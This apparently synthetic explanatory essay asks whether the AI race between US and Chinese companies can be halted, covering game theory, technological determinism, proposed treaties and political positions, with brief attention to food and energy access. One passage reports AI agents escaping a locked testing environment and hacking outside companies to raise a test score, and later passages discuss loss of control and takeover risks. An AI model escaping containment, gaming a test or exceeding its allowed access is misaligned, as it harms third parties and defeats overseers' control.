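# Whether the AI Race Can Be Halted, and What It Means for Food and Energy Access

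## Races, collective action and basic needs

The AI race is the competition to build more capable artificial intelligence before rivals do. The main competitors are companies in the United States and China, backed by their governments. People disagree about whether anyone can stop or slow such a race once several rivals have entered it. They also disagree about how it affects people who lack food or electricity. Some critics say the race takes money, power and attention that could have gone to these people, while many defenders expect AI to bring them cheaper food and energy. Both disputes depend on collective action, political scientists' term for what a group can get done when each member decides for itself. Stopping the race requires nearly every rival to comply, but a single willing funder can begin feeding people.

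### What makes a contest a race

A technological race is a contest in which rivals develop a technology faster than they otherwise would because each fears the other will have it first. This fear distinguishes a race from ordinary competition for customers. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no common definition of the term, and its editors cite an article that lists five separate races between the United States and China alone.

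*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues against calling AI development a race, because it has no finish line. The paper adds that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often helps its rivals speed up too. When OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, it kept quiet about its methods, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. The paper also suggests that talk of a race may help create one, since each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds to it. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can "win". They are weaker objections to the definition above, which doesn't require a finish line, because a mistaken fear of coming second speeds up work as much as a justified one.

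Calling something a race also does not settle whether its speed does harm. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the long, uncertain period before very capable AI arrives is the dangerous part, because governments may misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage answers that rivalry already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security.

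In late 2026, the American companies in the race include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap towards it, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The two countries' governments are also involved. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", but the US government has also held American companies back. In 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models (Fortune, 2026).

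The stakes of the race have risen because AI now does some of the work of building its successors. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to take over all AI research by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar period of five to seven days. IFP considers the evidence strong that this automation is advancing, but finds it much less clear how much it will speed up progress. If the effect is large, a small lead could widen quickly, which makes coming second look worse than before. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last, because chips, factories and electricity would still limit everyone.

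Faster progress also leaves less time to prevent loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. A small early example became public in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its model training in response.

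### Halting, moratorium, pacing and steering

People who want to "slow AI down" can mean different things. A halt means stopping work on more capable AI, with no date set for resuming.

A moratorium, which many writers call a pause, is a halt that lasts until a stated condition is met. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures. Its signatories call for a "prohibition" that covers only superintelligence, but this is a moratorium because they would lift it once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. A moratorium whose condition can never be met is in effect a permanent halt.

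Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work keeps up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that each choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing at full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability the world can handle, rises at its own steady rate. Firms that pace let capability advance with the threshold, though they may race while capability is below it. Daniel Eth, quoted by Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, draws the distinction more loosely, comparing pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to refusing to bolt a rocket engine to the car.

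The word "pacing" spread through "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not yet asking anyone to change speed. Some company leaders did call for a slowdown that autumn.

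A company or government steers AI development by moving money, staff and compute (the specialised chips AI needs and running time on them) towards safer kinds of AI. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes AI tools that help solve particular problems, which it welcomes, from superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson want American leadership to mean AI that is more reliable and safe as well as more capable.

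In practice the proposals overlap. IFP calls its approach pacing, but it largely recommends steering. If automated research crosses a danger threshold, resources would shift from the riskiest work into safety research or wider use of existing AI. Capability might then still grow much faster than it does today. The distinctions matter because the proposals require different amounts of cooperation. A company can steer on its own and still have something to sell, but if it halts on its own, it leaves AI development to its competitors.

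### Why rivals who would rather stop keep going

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does what suits it best and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Public goods are the standard example. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains them through star-gazing. If a town dims its lights, everyone nearby sees the meteors better. One person's view takes nothing from another's, and nobody can exclude a neighbour who leaves a porch lamp on. That neighbour is a free rider, someone who enjoys the benefit without contributing to it. If enough people free ride, the sky stays too bright to see the meteors well.

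Safety from runaway AI works the same way. If most developers held back and the danger fell, a developer that kept going would benefit from the added safety without having to hold back itself.

A state can deal with free riders inside its borders by taxing, regulating and punishing them. Washington's power over the releases of Anthropic and OpenAI is an example. No such authority exists between countries, so an agreement has to give each member its own reasons to keep it. Barrett finds that this is easier in small groups. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes, each can credibly threaten to resume polluting if the other does. The threat is weaker when there are many members, because the countries that carry it out also hurt themselves. For example, other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, even after the United States stayed out.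 AI is a fairly favourable case in this respect, since few countries can compete at the frontier. Talks between the two main competitors are still at an early stage. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to discuss pacing in a dialogue planned for September 2026, but did not expect it to produce a treaty.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, offers two models of a race. The two races look alike to an outside observer, but the rivals keep racing for different reasons.

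In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Two grocers on the same street, both tired of working Sundays, could face the same problem. If both closed, they would sell about the same over the week and have a day off. But if one closes, the other can open and take the whole street's Sunday trade, and if one opens, the other has to open too or lose its share. So both work every Sunday. Agreeing to close would not help much, because each would be tempted to break the promise even if certain that the other would keep it. They need something that makes opening less attractive than closing, such as a Sunday trading law.

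In a trust game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if the other races. In panic buying, for example, a shop has enough flour for everyone who buys the usual amount, and nobody wants to hoard it for its own sake. A shopper who expects the others to buy normally will do the same, but one who expects them to clear the shelves will try to get there first, and the shelves empty although nobody wanted that. Reassurance can be enough to prevent this, because shoppers who see full shelves and ordinary baskets no longer have a reason to hoard. Economists also call a trust game an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but may each run off after a hare.

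One of the main disputes about the AI race is whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. Axios used "prisoner's dilemma" in a headline about the AI companies. Roussel and colleagues cite several scholars who think the race between states is a trust game, because a country that fears losing control of superintelligence would not want to build it first if its rival held off. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed earlier arms races in both ways, as Dasdan (2026) notes in a survey of the field in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Watching the racers cannot settle the question, since grocers and hoarders alike end up doing what none of them wanted. The answer depends on how each side weighs catastrophe against defeat, and on what it would do if it believed the other had stopped.

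### Weakest links and sums

Public goods also differ in how individual efforts add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) notes that economists usually treat the total as a simple sum, but that other rules matter too. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its least generous member provides. For example, if each person forges one link of a chain, the weakest link limits how much the chain can hold.

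Wiping out a disease is Barrett's clearest example of a weakest-link good, because one country that still harbours the disease can reinfect the rest. Cutting greenhouse gases is what Barrett calls a summation good, or more plainly an additive good, because each tonne cut helps equally wherever the cut takes place.

A halt to AI development is close to a weakest-link good. Fudenberg and Koh model the danger as depending on the frontier, the capability of the leading firm. If one firm stops and an equally capable rival does not, the frontier keeps moving. One determined defector can therefore undo everyone else's restraint if it can reach the frontier. A developer far behind can continue for some time without adding to the danger, so a halt needs the compliance of the few leaders and of those who could catch up, a group that grows as knowledge leaks.

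Weakest-link goods are often considered easier to supply than additive ones. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall tends to be milder because any member's low contribution limits the total, so no one can slack off and rely on others to make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, as the theory predicts.

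That is little reason for comfort about AI, because a developer that breaks a halt may get a lead over all its rivals, while someone who forges a bad link only saves a little effort and gets a bad chain. This may be why Barrett's later book, *Why cooperate?*, gives "mutual restraint" a chapter separate from weakest links. In his work on disease, too, eradication needs only coordination if the last infected country gains by eliminating the disease once all the others have done so. If it does not gain even then, eradication is a prisoner's dilemma. The weakest-link structure makes a single defection more damaging, but whether anyone wants to defect depends on what each party stands to gain or lose.

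Feeding people is additive, meaning that each contribution adds to the total. A meal is not itself a public good, since only one person can eat it, but donors all want hunger to fall, and each is tempted to leave the paying to others. Barrett warns that when one country gives more to an additive good, others may give less. Even so, a donor's money buys food whether or not anyone else contributes, and half the money needed still feeds many people, whereas a partial halt to the AI race may achieve nothing. Bringing electricity to homes works in much the same way as feeding people, one connection or solar kit at a time.

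Voluntary funding can fall short even when the benefits far exceed the cost. Eradicating smallpox took about $100 million on top of the cost of ordinary control, spread over roughly ten years, and has saved about $1.35 billion a year since. Yet Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly", and the campaign nearly failed.

The two questions need different evidence. Whether the AI race can be halted depends on who could defect, whether they would want to, and whether the others would find out in time. Access to food and power depends mostly on how much money is spent on it and how well, and improving it does not have to wait for an AI treaty. A halt would not feed anyone by itself, since investors who stopped buying chips could put their money into something else. The two questions are connected where AI and basic needs draw on the same supplies, or where AI makes food and power cheaper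 to provide.

### Hunger and access to electricity

United Nations agencies measure hunger in more than one way, and the figures cannot be added together. Acute hunger, formally called acute food insecurity, is a lack of food at a particular time severe enough to threaten lives or livelihoods. Common causes are war, drought and sudden price rises. The agencies grade it on the five-phase Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which runs from minimal trouble to famine. Their headline counts include people in the third phase, "crisis", or worse, whose households need urgent help.

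The Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN's food agency, defines people as chronically undernourished if their usual diet gives them too little energy for a normal, active and healthy life. It estimates their share of a population from the food a country has available, how unevenly people consume it, and how much energy they need. A farming family may be undernourished for years without appearing in the crisis figures. Acute hunger can develop within weeks, for example in a besieged city where people previously had adequate diets. Emergency food can relieve acute hunger, but chronic undernourishment usually calls for higher incomes or better harvests.

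The usual standard for electricity access comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Under it, a household has access when it can get enough electricity, from the grid or a large enough solar kit, for several light bulbs, phone charging, a radio and perhaps a fan or a television, with room for its use to grow. The standard is low and covers only homes, so a village can have full access while its clinic has no refrigerator for vaccines and its mill still runs on diesel.

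## The case that the race cannot be stopped

People who call the AI race unstoppable may mean one of three things. The most modest claim is that somebody will build the technology eventually, whatever anyone does now. Another is that no racer can gain by stopping alone, because its rivals would carry on. The boldest is that the racers could not stop together even if they all wanted to. People often defend the boldest claim with evidence for the other two, but neither of those implies it.

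If someone is certain to build superintelligence eventually, a permanent halt is impossible, but the technology could still be five years away or fifty. A moratorium is temporary, so the people who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement could accept that superintelligence will arrive one day and still want to prohibit it for now.

Or suppose that no racer ever gains by stopping alone. The two Sunday grocers were in that position, and a trading law could still close both shops. Racers like them need an agreement, but that doesn't settle whether they can get one. Anyone who claims they can't has to explain why an agreement would fail, for example because cheating would go unnoticed, or because one racer would rather keep going even if everyone else had stopped.

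### Invention sooner or later

The claim about eventual invention belongs to technological determinism, a family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. It is mostly critics who use the term, but the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, openly defend an extreme version of the view. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue roughly as follows:

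1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so inventions can come only in certain orders.
2. Once the earlier ones exist, somebody soon makes the next, and it matters little who.
3. Societies that face similar problems find similar solutions, even without any contact.
4. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
5. AI that can replace human workers offers such an advantage.

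They conclude that someone will build AI agents able to do entire jobs. They argue that people today can speed this up or leave it to others, and that anyone who puts up barriers "will only delay the inevitable".

The first premise is hard to dispute, since nobody could have built a telescope before learning to grind lenses. The founders support the second with inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The writer Kevin Kelly (2010) had already drawn a similar lesson from such cases, including the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. He suggested that if inventions converge in this way,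 replaying history should produce them in much the same order.

Barnett and colleagues extend the pattern to AI. They estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained the model two years later.

The founders cite Mexico as evidence for convergence. When Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, money, tax officials and standing armies. They compare this to the eyes of octopuses and humans, which evolved independently and work in much the same way.

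The last two premises are about incentives. Governments have held back nuclear power, which had substitutes, but not nuclear weapons, which in the founders' view had none. They argue that AI has no substitute either, because it could raise output in nearly every kind of work, so a country that refused it would fall far behind. They also expect agents to outcompete tools that only assist people. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once.

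The evidence of simultaneous discovery is strong, but it comes from inventions that nobody was trying to stop. It shows that the world would have had cheap aluminium without Hall, but not what would have happened if every government able to forbid the process had done so. It is therefore better evidence that one inventor achieves little by holding back than that all inventors would fail if they held back together.

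The founders claim less than their essay's title suggests. Early in the essay, they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses. By the end of their discussion of history, they concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, and deny only that people can forgo it entirely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more careful version of this idea, the "technological completion conjecture," in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. A capability here is something people can do, such as flying or curing a disease, rather than a particular machine. Neglecting a line of research does not block a capability permanently,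 because other research may open an indirect route to it. Better instruments and understanding may also make the direct route easy enough to need only a tiny effort.

If that is right, a moratorium on AI would become harder to maintain over time. Chips and algorithms would keep improving for other purposes, and more people would be able to break the moratorium.

But the conjecture does not specify when capabilities will be developed. Bostrom accepts that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen somewhere else, or inventions might arrive slowly instead. Nor does the conjecture imply that people will use a capability once they have it. It could also be false. Some capabilities may be too difficult to reach however long people try, and people may never develop others that they could have reached,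 for example if they permanently banned superintelligence while the rest of science continued.

### The wheel, the time limit and the job advert

The most detailed reply to Mechanize came three weeks later from Luke Drago, whose company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to keep people in work. In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Drago compares the position of Mechanize's founders to John Calvin's doctrine that God decided before anyone's birth who would be saved.

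Drago's best-known counterexample is the wheel, which Mechanize lists among the inventions that separate civilisations all reached. The peoples of Mesoamerica knew about wheels and put them on children's toys, but they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They did have roads, including a raised Maya causeway that ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. Drago disputes the usual explanation, that they lacked animals to pull carts, by pointing out that people can push handcarts and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

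The absence of carts in Mesoamerica is a real problem for the claim that similar societies build the same things in the same order, but less of a problem for the premise about overwhelming advantage. Nobody there seems to have decided to do without carts, and no neighbour had them, so lacking them was no disadvantage relative to the neighbours. AI companies, by contrast, can see what their rivals release. The example shows that a useful technology can go unused for centuries, but not that people can deliberately leave one unused while others are trying to get it.

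A defender of determinism might answer that Mexico City is full of cars today. Drago objects that this makes the thesis impossible to falsify, since a defender can always say that a missing technology will come later. The term "overwhelming advantage" has a similar problem. If the only test of an overwhelming advantage is whether people developed the technology despite opposition, the historical record could never count against the theory.

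The charge of circular reasoning is partly fair. Mechanize's founders do give a separate reason for their hardest case, human cloning. They argue that a country that cloned people would wait decades for any benefit, which someone could have worked out before knowing whether cloning would spread. But they never say how long the world would have to go without a decisive technology before they would admit to being wrong. Bostrom states what would make the completion conjecture false, but no finite delay could refute it either. A prediction with no date may still be true, but it is a poor guide to whether a ten-year moratorium would hold.

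Drago also points out that the founders end their essay by advertising for software engineers, and in effect asks why anyone needs to work for an outcome that is certain. The same question applies to Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and to Calvin, who preached to people whose fate was supposedly already settled.

The founders invite applicants to help "accelerate the inevitable", which is not a contradiction, because people can want an inevitable thing to happen sooner. But it does imply that the timing is not fixed. If hiring engineers can bring automation forward, engineers who decline the job can delay it a little.

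Drago goes further and argues that AI arrived early because of choices people made. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although Drago thinks secrecy would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with donors who expected no return. Drago says most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago believes that decisions like these brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, but the argument holds even if the true number is much smaller, because people who chose to speed up AI could have chosen not to.

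Part of the reply is weaker now than it was in 2025, when Drago argued that a few scarce researchers controlled the pace of AI and that Meta had offered one of them more than a billion dollars. Skilled people still matter, but AI now does some of the work of building its successors, so a company that loses researchers can use AI to replace part of their work.

### Competition as a filter

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a better foundation for determinism with an argument he calls military–economic adaptationism. It requires only that societies compete, not that they think alike or that inventions be obvious.

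Suppose several neighbouring kingdoms learn of a new weapon. Some adopt it, and others refuse because they think it barbaric. Over the following generations, the kingdoms that refused either lose wars and land or give in and copy their neighbours. A century later, the weapon is everywhere because competition removed the states that kept refusing it, even though most of the rulers might have preferred a world without it.

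This explains how a technology can spread even when nearly everyone involved opposes it, and it fits AI better than the story of Hall and Héroult does. A government that thinks superintelligence is dangerous may still fund it because it fears what happens to governments that don't. It also explains why determinists and their critics disagree, since Dafoe thinks both can be right at different scales. A historian studying many states over several centuries may see competition deciding nearly everything, while one studying a single laboratory over five years sees people making decisions.

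But the filter only works if some kingdoms adopt the weapon, because if all of them refuse, none loses by refusing. Dafoe's mechanism therefore strongly supports the claim that stopping alone puts a state at a disadvantage, but gives much weaker support to the claim that states cannot stop together. It supports the second claim by suggesting that agreements would be fragile, since one state that breaks an agreement can force the rest to follow.

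The pressure also varies in strength. Countries tend to adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more of them, and competition takes time to have an effect. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, cites the Amish as people who have resisted modern incentives for generations. But the Amish live in a country whose army defends them whether or not they use its technology. The United States and China have no such protector, so a better comparison for them would be the feudal societies that, as the reply acknowledges, more efficient neighbours would have conquered.

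### "If we stop, China will not"

In American politics, the argument from competition is usually about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of it in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which urged the United States to keep a clear lead, partly so that it would have time to spare for safety.

By September 2026 the argument was the standard official reply to calls for a slowdown. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had just asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. President Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but suggested that winning would itself help with the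 risks. Two days later House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

The argument has three steps: China would not stop if the United States did, China would then take the lead, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of continuing the race. The third step depends on how a government weighs defeat against catastrophe, which also determines whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. The first two steps are claims about China, and there is some evidence on each.

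Some Chinese commentators are as suspicious of American intentions as Johnson is of Chinese ones. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted several of them for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought Americans assume that other countries will treat them as they would treat other countries. The Chinese foreign ministry called for AI that benefits everyone and criticised "fear-mongering", but did not offer to slow down.

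A state newspaper chooses its experts, so these quotations show what Beijing was willing to publish rather than what its leaders would do if the United States stopped. Still, the suspicion has some basis. Along with his proposal, Amodei requested tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as a plan to slow China more than the United States. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries kept going.

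All this makes it likely that China would keep going if the United States stopped without an agreement. It doesn't show whether China would keep going under an agreement it could verify.

The second step, that China would take the lead, is more doubtful than it sounds. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports an argument that China's progress depends closely on the pace in the United States, so stronger American regulation might slow both countries. This fits Arbel and Tokson's point about leaking knowledge, because a company that learns by copying the best American model has less to copy if that model stops improving.

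China is now close to catching up. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and a JPMorgan analysis that found recent Chinese models close to the American frontier, free to download and much cheaper to run. Even if Chinese companies slowed down without American models to learn from, they could overtake a paused American industry with a little work of their own. An American pause might well slow progress at the frontier, but it would probably not preserve the American lead for long. That trade may be acceptable to someone who mainly fears superintelligence, but it will not be to someone who mainly fears China.

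The claim that no racer gains by stopping alone is fairly strong, at least for a country that cares a great deal about being first. Even some critics of determinism accept it in practice. *Water Above the Ocean*, for example, attacks Mechanize for treating speed as harmless but also opposes a unilateral halt to American AI.

Politicians often use arguments against one country stopping alone to reject any halt at all. Johnson's argument, for example, shows at most that the United States should not stop by itself, but Johnson used it to reject a moratorium of any kind. Yet in the same remarks, according to Reuters, Johnson rejected the idea of an international agency but said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, needed to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another" about AI. There seems to be little reason for the two presidents to discuss AI unless they can make meaningful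 commitments, and if they can, a joint slowdown is possible in principle.

A better case that the race cannot be stopped starts with current politics. Trump told the United Nations that the US government rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress is divided and inactive, and judges that neither major safety laws nor global cooperation is likely before something goes badly wrong. Rival countries suspect that each other's proposals are tricks. While they argue, the technology gets cheaper and more developers get close to the frontier, so an agreement that is hard to reach today may be harder in five years.

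That is a serious argument, but it is a forecast about particular governments, whose positions can change faster than the laws of physics or economics that Mechanize appeals to. Polling cited by ChinaTechNews found that about eight in ten Americans, including majorities of both parties' supporters, want more regulation of AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fears of catastrophe had already put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' planned meeting that month, and its full title also cautions against counting them out.

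The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects more generally that determinists treat humanity's ability to act together as fixed at its present low level. Kulveit sees a trend towards more cooperation, and a civilisation that could act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. The trend may be too slow to matter for AI. But a determinist who claims that joint restraint is impossible at least needs an argument that states will not get better at it, and neither simultaneous discovery nor the Aztecs' street grids show that they won't.

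### Order and timing

Even if someone will eventually build superintelligence, people can still influence which other technologies exist by then. Drago calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up the technologies that protect people relative to the ones that endanger them. For example, developers can build software for defending computer networks before anyone builds the software for attacking them. Drago's main precedent is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power while it was still too expensive to compete, and their spending helped make it cheap.

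The precedent is encouraging about the order in which technologies are developed, but solar panels compete with coal plants by producing the same electricity. Drago hopes that AI built to help workers could compete in the same way with AI built to replace them, but admits there is no guarantee. Mechanize's robot cleaners are a reason for doubt, because a replacement may be cheaper than a helper that still needs a person in the room.

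Timing can matter even when the outcome is the same. *Water Above the Ocean* illustrates this with the end of British rule. The American colonies, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent eventually, because Britain was too small to govern them for ever. But Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people, killed hundreds of thousands, and left the country with borders it still disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The fact that all of them became independent leaves out most of what mattered to the people who lived there.

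Delaying AI by a few years could give researchers time to learn how to keep a very capable system under control, or governments time to prepare for the loss of many jobs. The delay would be worth much less if everyone simply waited. People would also go without whatever cures and cheaper goods the technology might have brought in the meantime. Mechanize's founders disagree with those who want to slow down mainly over whether delay would do more good than harm. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible, but oppose it because they expect full automation to bring material abundance and much longer lives. They discuss these expected benefits in two paragraphs at the end of their essay and do not estimate what could go wrong.

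## The case that the race can be stopped by agreement

People who want a halt or a moratorium argue that racing is less in the racers' interest than it seems, so governments have good reason to hold back together. They also argue that training a powerful model takes so many chips and so much electricity that anyone who broke an agreement would struggle to hide it.

### What the proposals would stop

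The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories include eight Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The one-sentence statement leaves open how a prohibition on superintelligence would work. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads it as opposing any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, and thinks making that view common knowledge is useful even without a policy attached.

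Nobody can tell in advance which step that would be, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty that would stop developers well short of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models on that scale.

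Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI models and building specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Only monitored sites could have more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a joint council and press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. They admit that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead and some useful AI, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. They suggest starting with exchanges of information and building up from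 there.

The halt could last for decades. One condition for lifting it might be that researchers had spent years solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed first period in which a new organisation would work out when to relax the limits.

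A country could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty that starts building a data centre big enough to catch up. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. But a fixed period would let companies that expect the limits to lapse spend that time preparing to advance quickly afterwards.

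### Why winning could be dangerous for the winner

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute the argument, made by Leopold Aschenbrenner and others, that the United States should rush to build superintelligence as it once rushed to build the atomic bomb. They accept its assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. But they argue that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

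If the United States started a crash programme to build superintelligence and China found out, China would expect its nuclear weapons to stop protecting it once the programme succeeded. It would therefore have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Secrecy wouldn't prevent this, because the data centres would be too big to hide. China would have no reason to attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need the programme. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

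If the programme survived, its makers would still have to control what they had built. A system able to overpower the Chinese army could overpower the American one too. A decisive lead is likely only if AI improves very suddenly, since gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Sudden progress also leaves researchers the least time to develop new ways to control AI.

Even a system that obeyed its owners could greatly harm the country that built it. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. A coup would become much easier. Katzke and Futerman point out that this could end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

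Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustrative example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so a government could comply even if it thought its rival was probably cheating. This is why they think inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

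The result depends heavily on the numbers. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a government would need to think its rival more likely than not to comply. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government races. The United States believes its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

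Their argument is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence to dominate the world and still want to race for it. It is less persuasive to a leader who thinks the system would be easy to control, or who expects AI to be merely very useful.

### Whether there is a prize

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of mental work. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, because they think supporters of racing see the situation that way, and then correct the payoffs one at a time. The table shows what a country gets in each case.

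| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the full costs of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With a smaller prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Advocates of an agreement argue that supporters of racing understate its dangers by treating alignment as the only serious safety problem. Obedient AI could still help a dictator, provoke a preventive war, or gradually take over decisions that people used to make. Preventing these things takes laws and negotiations, which are hard to speed up. A race also hurts alignment research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition keeps a company from stopping when a model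 fails them.

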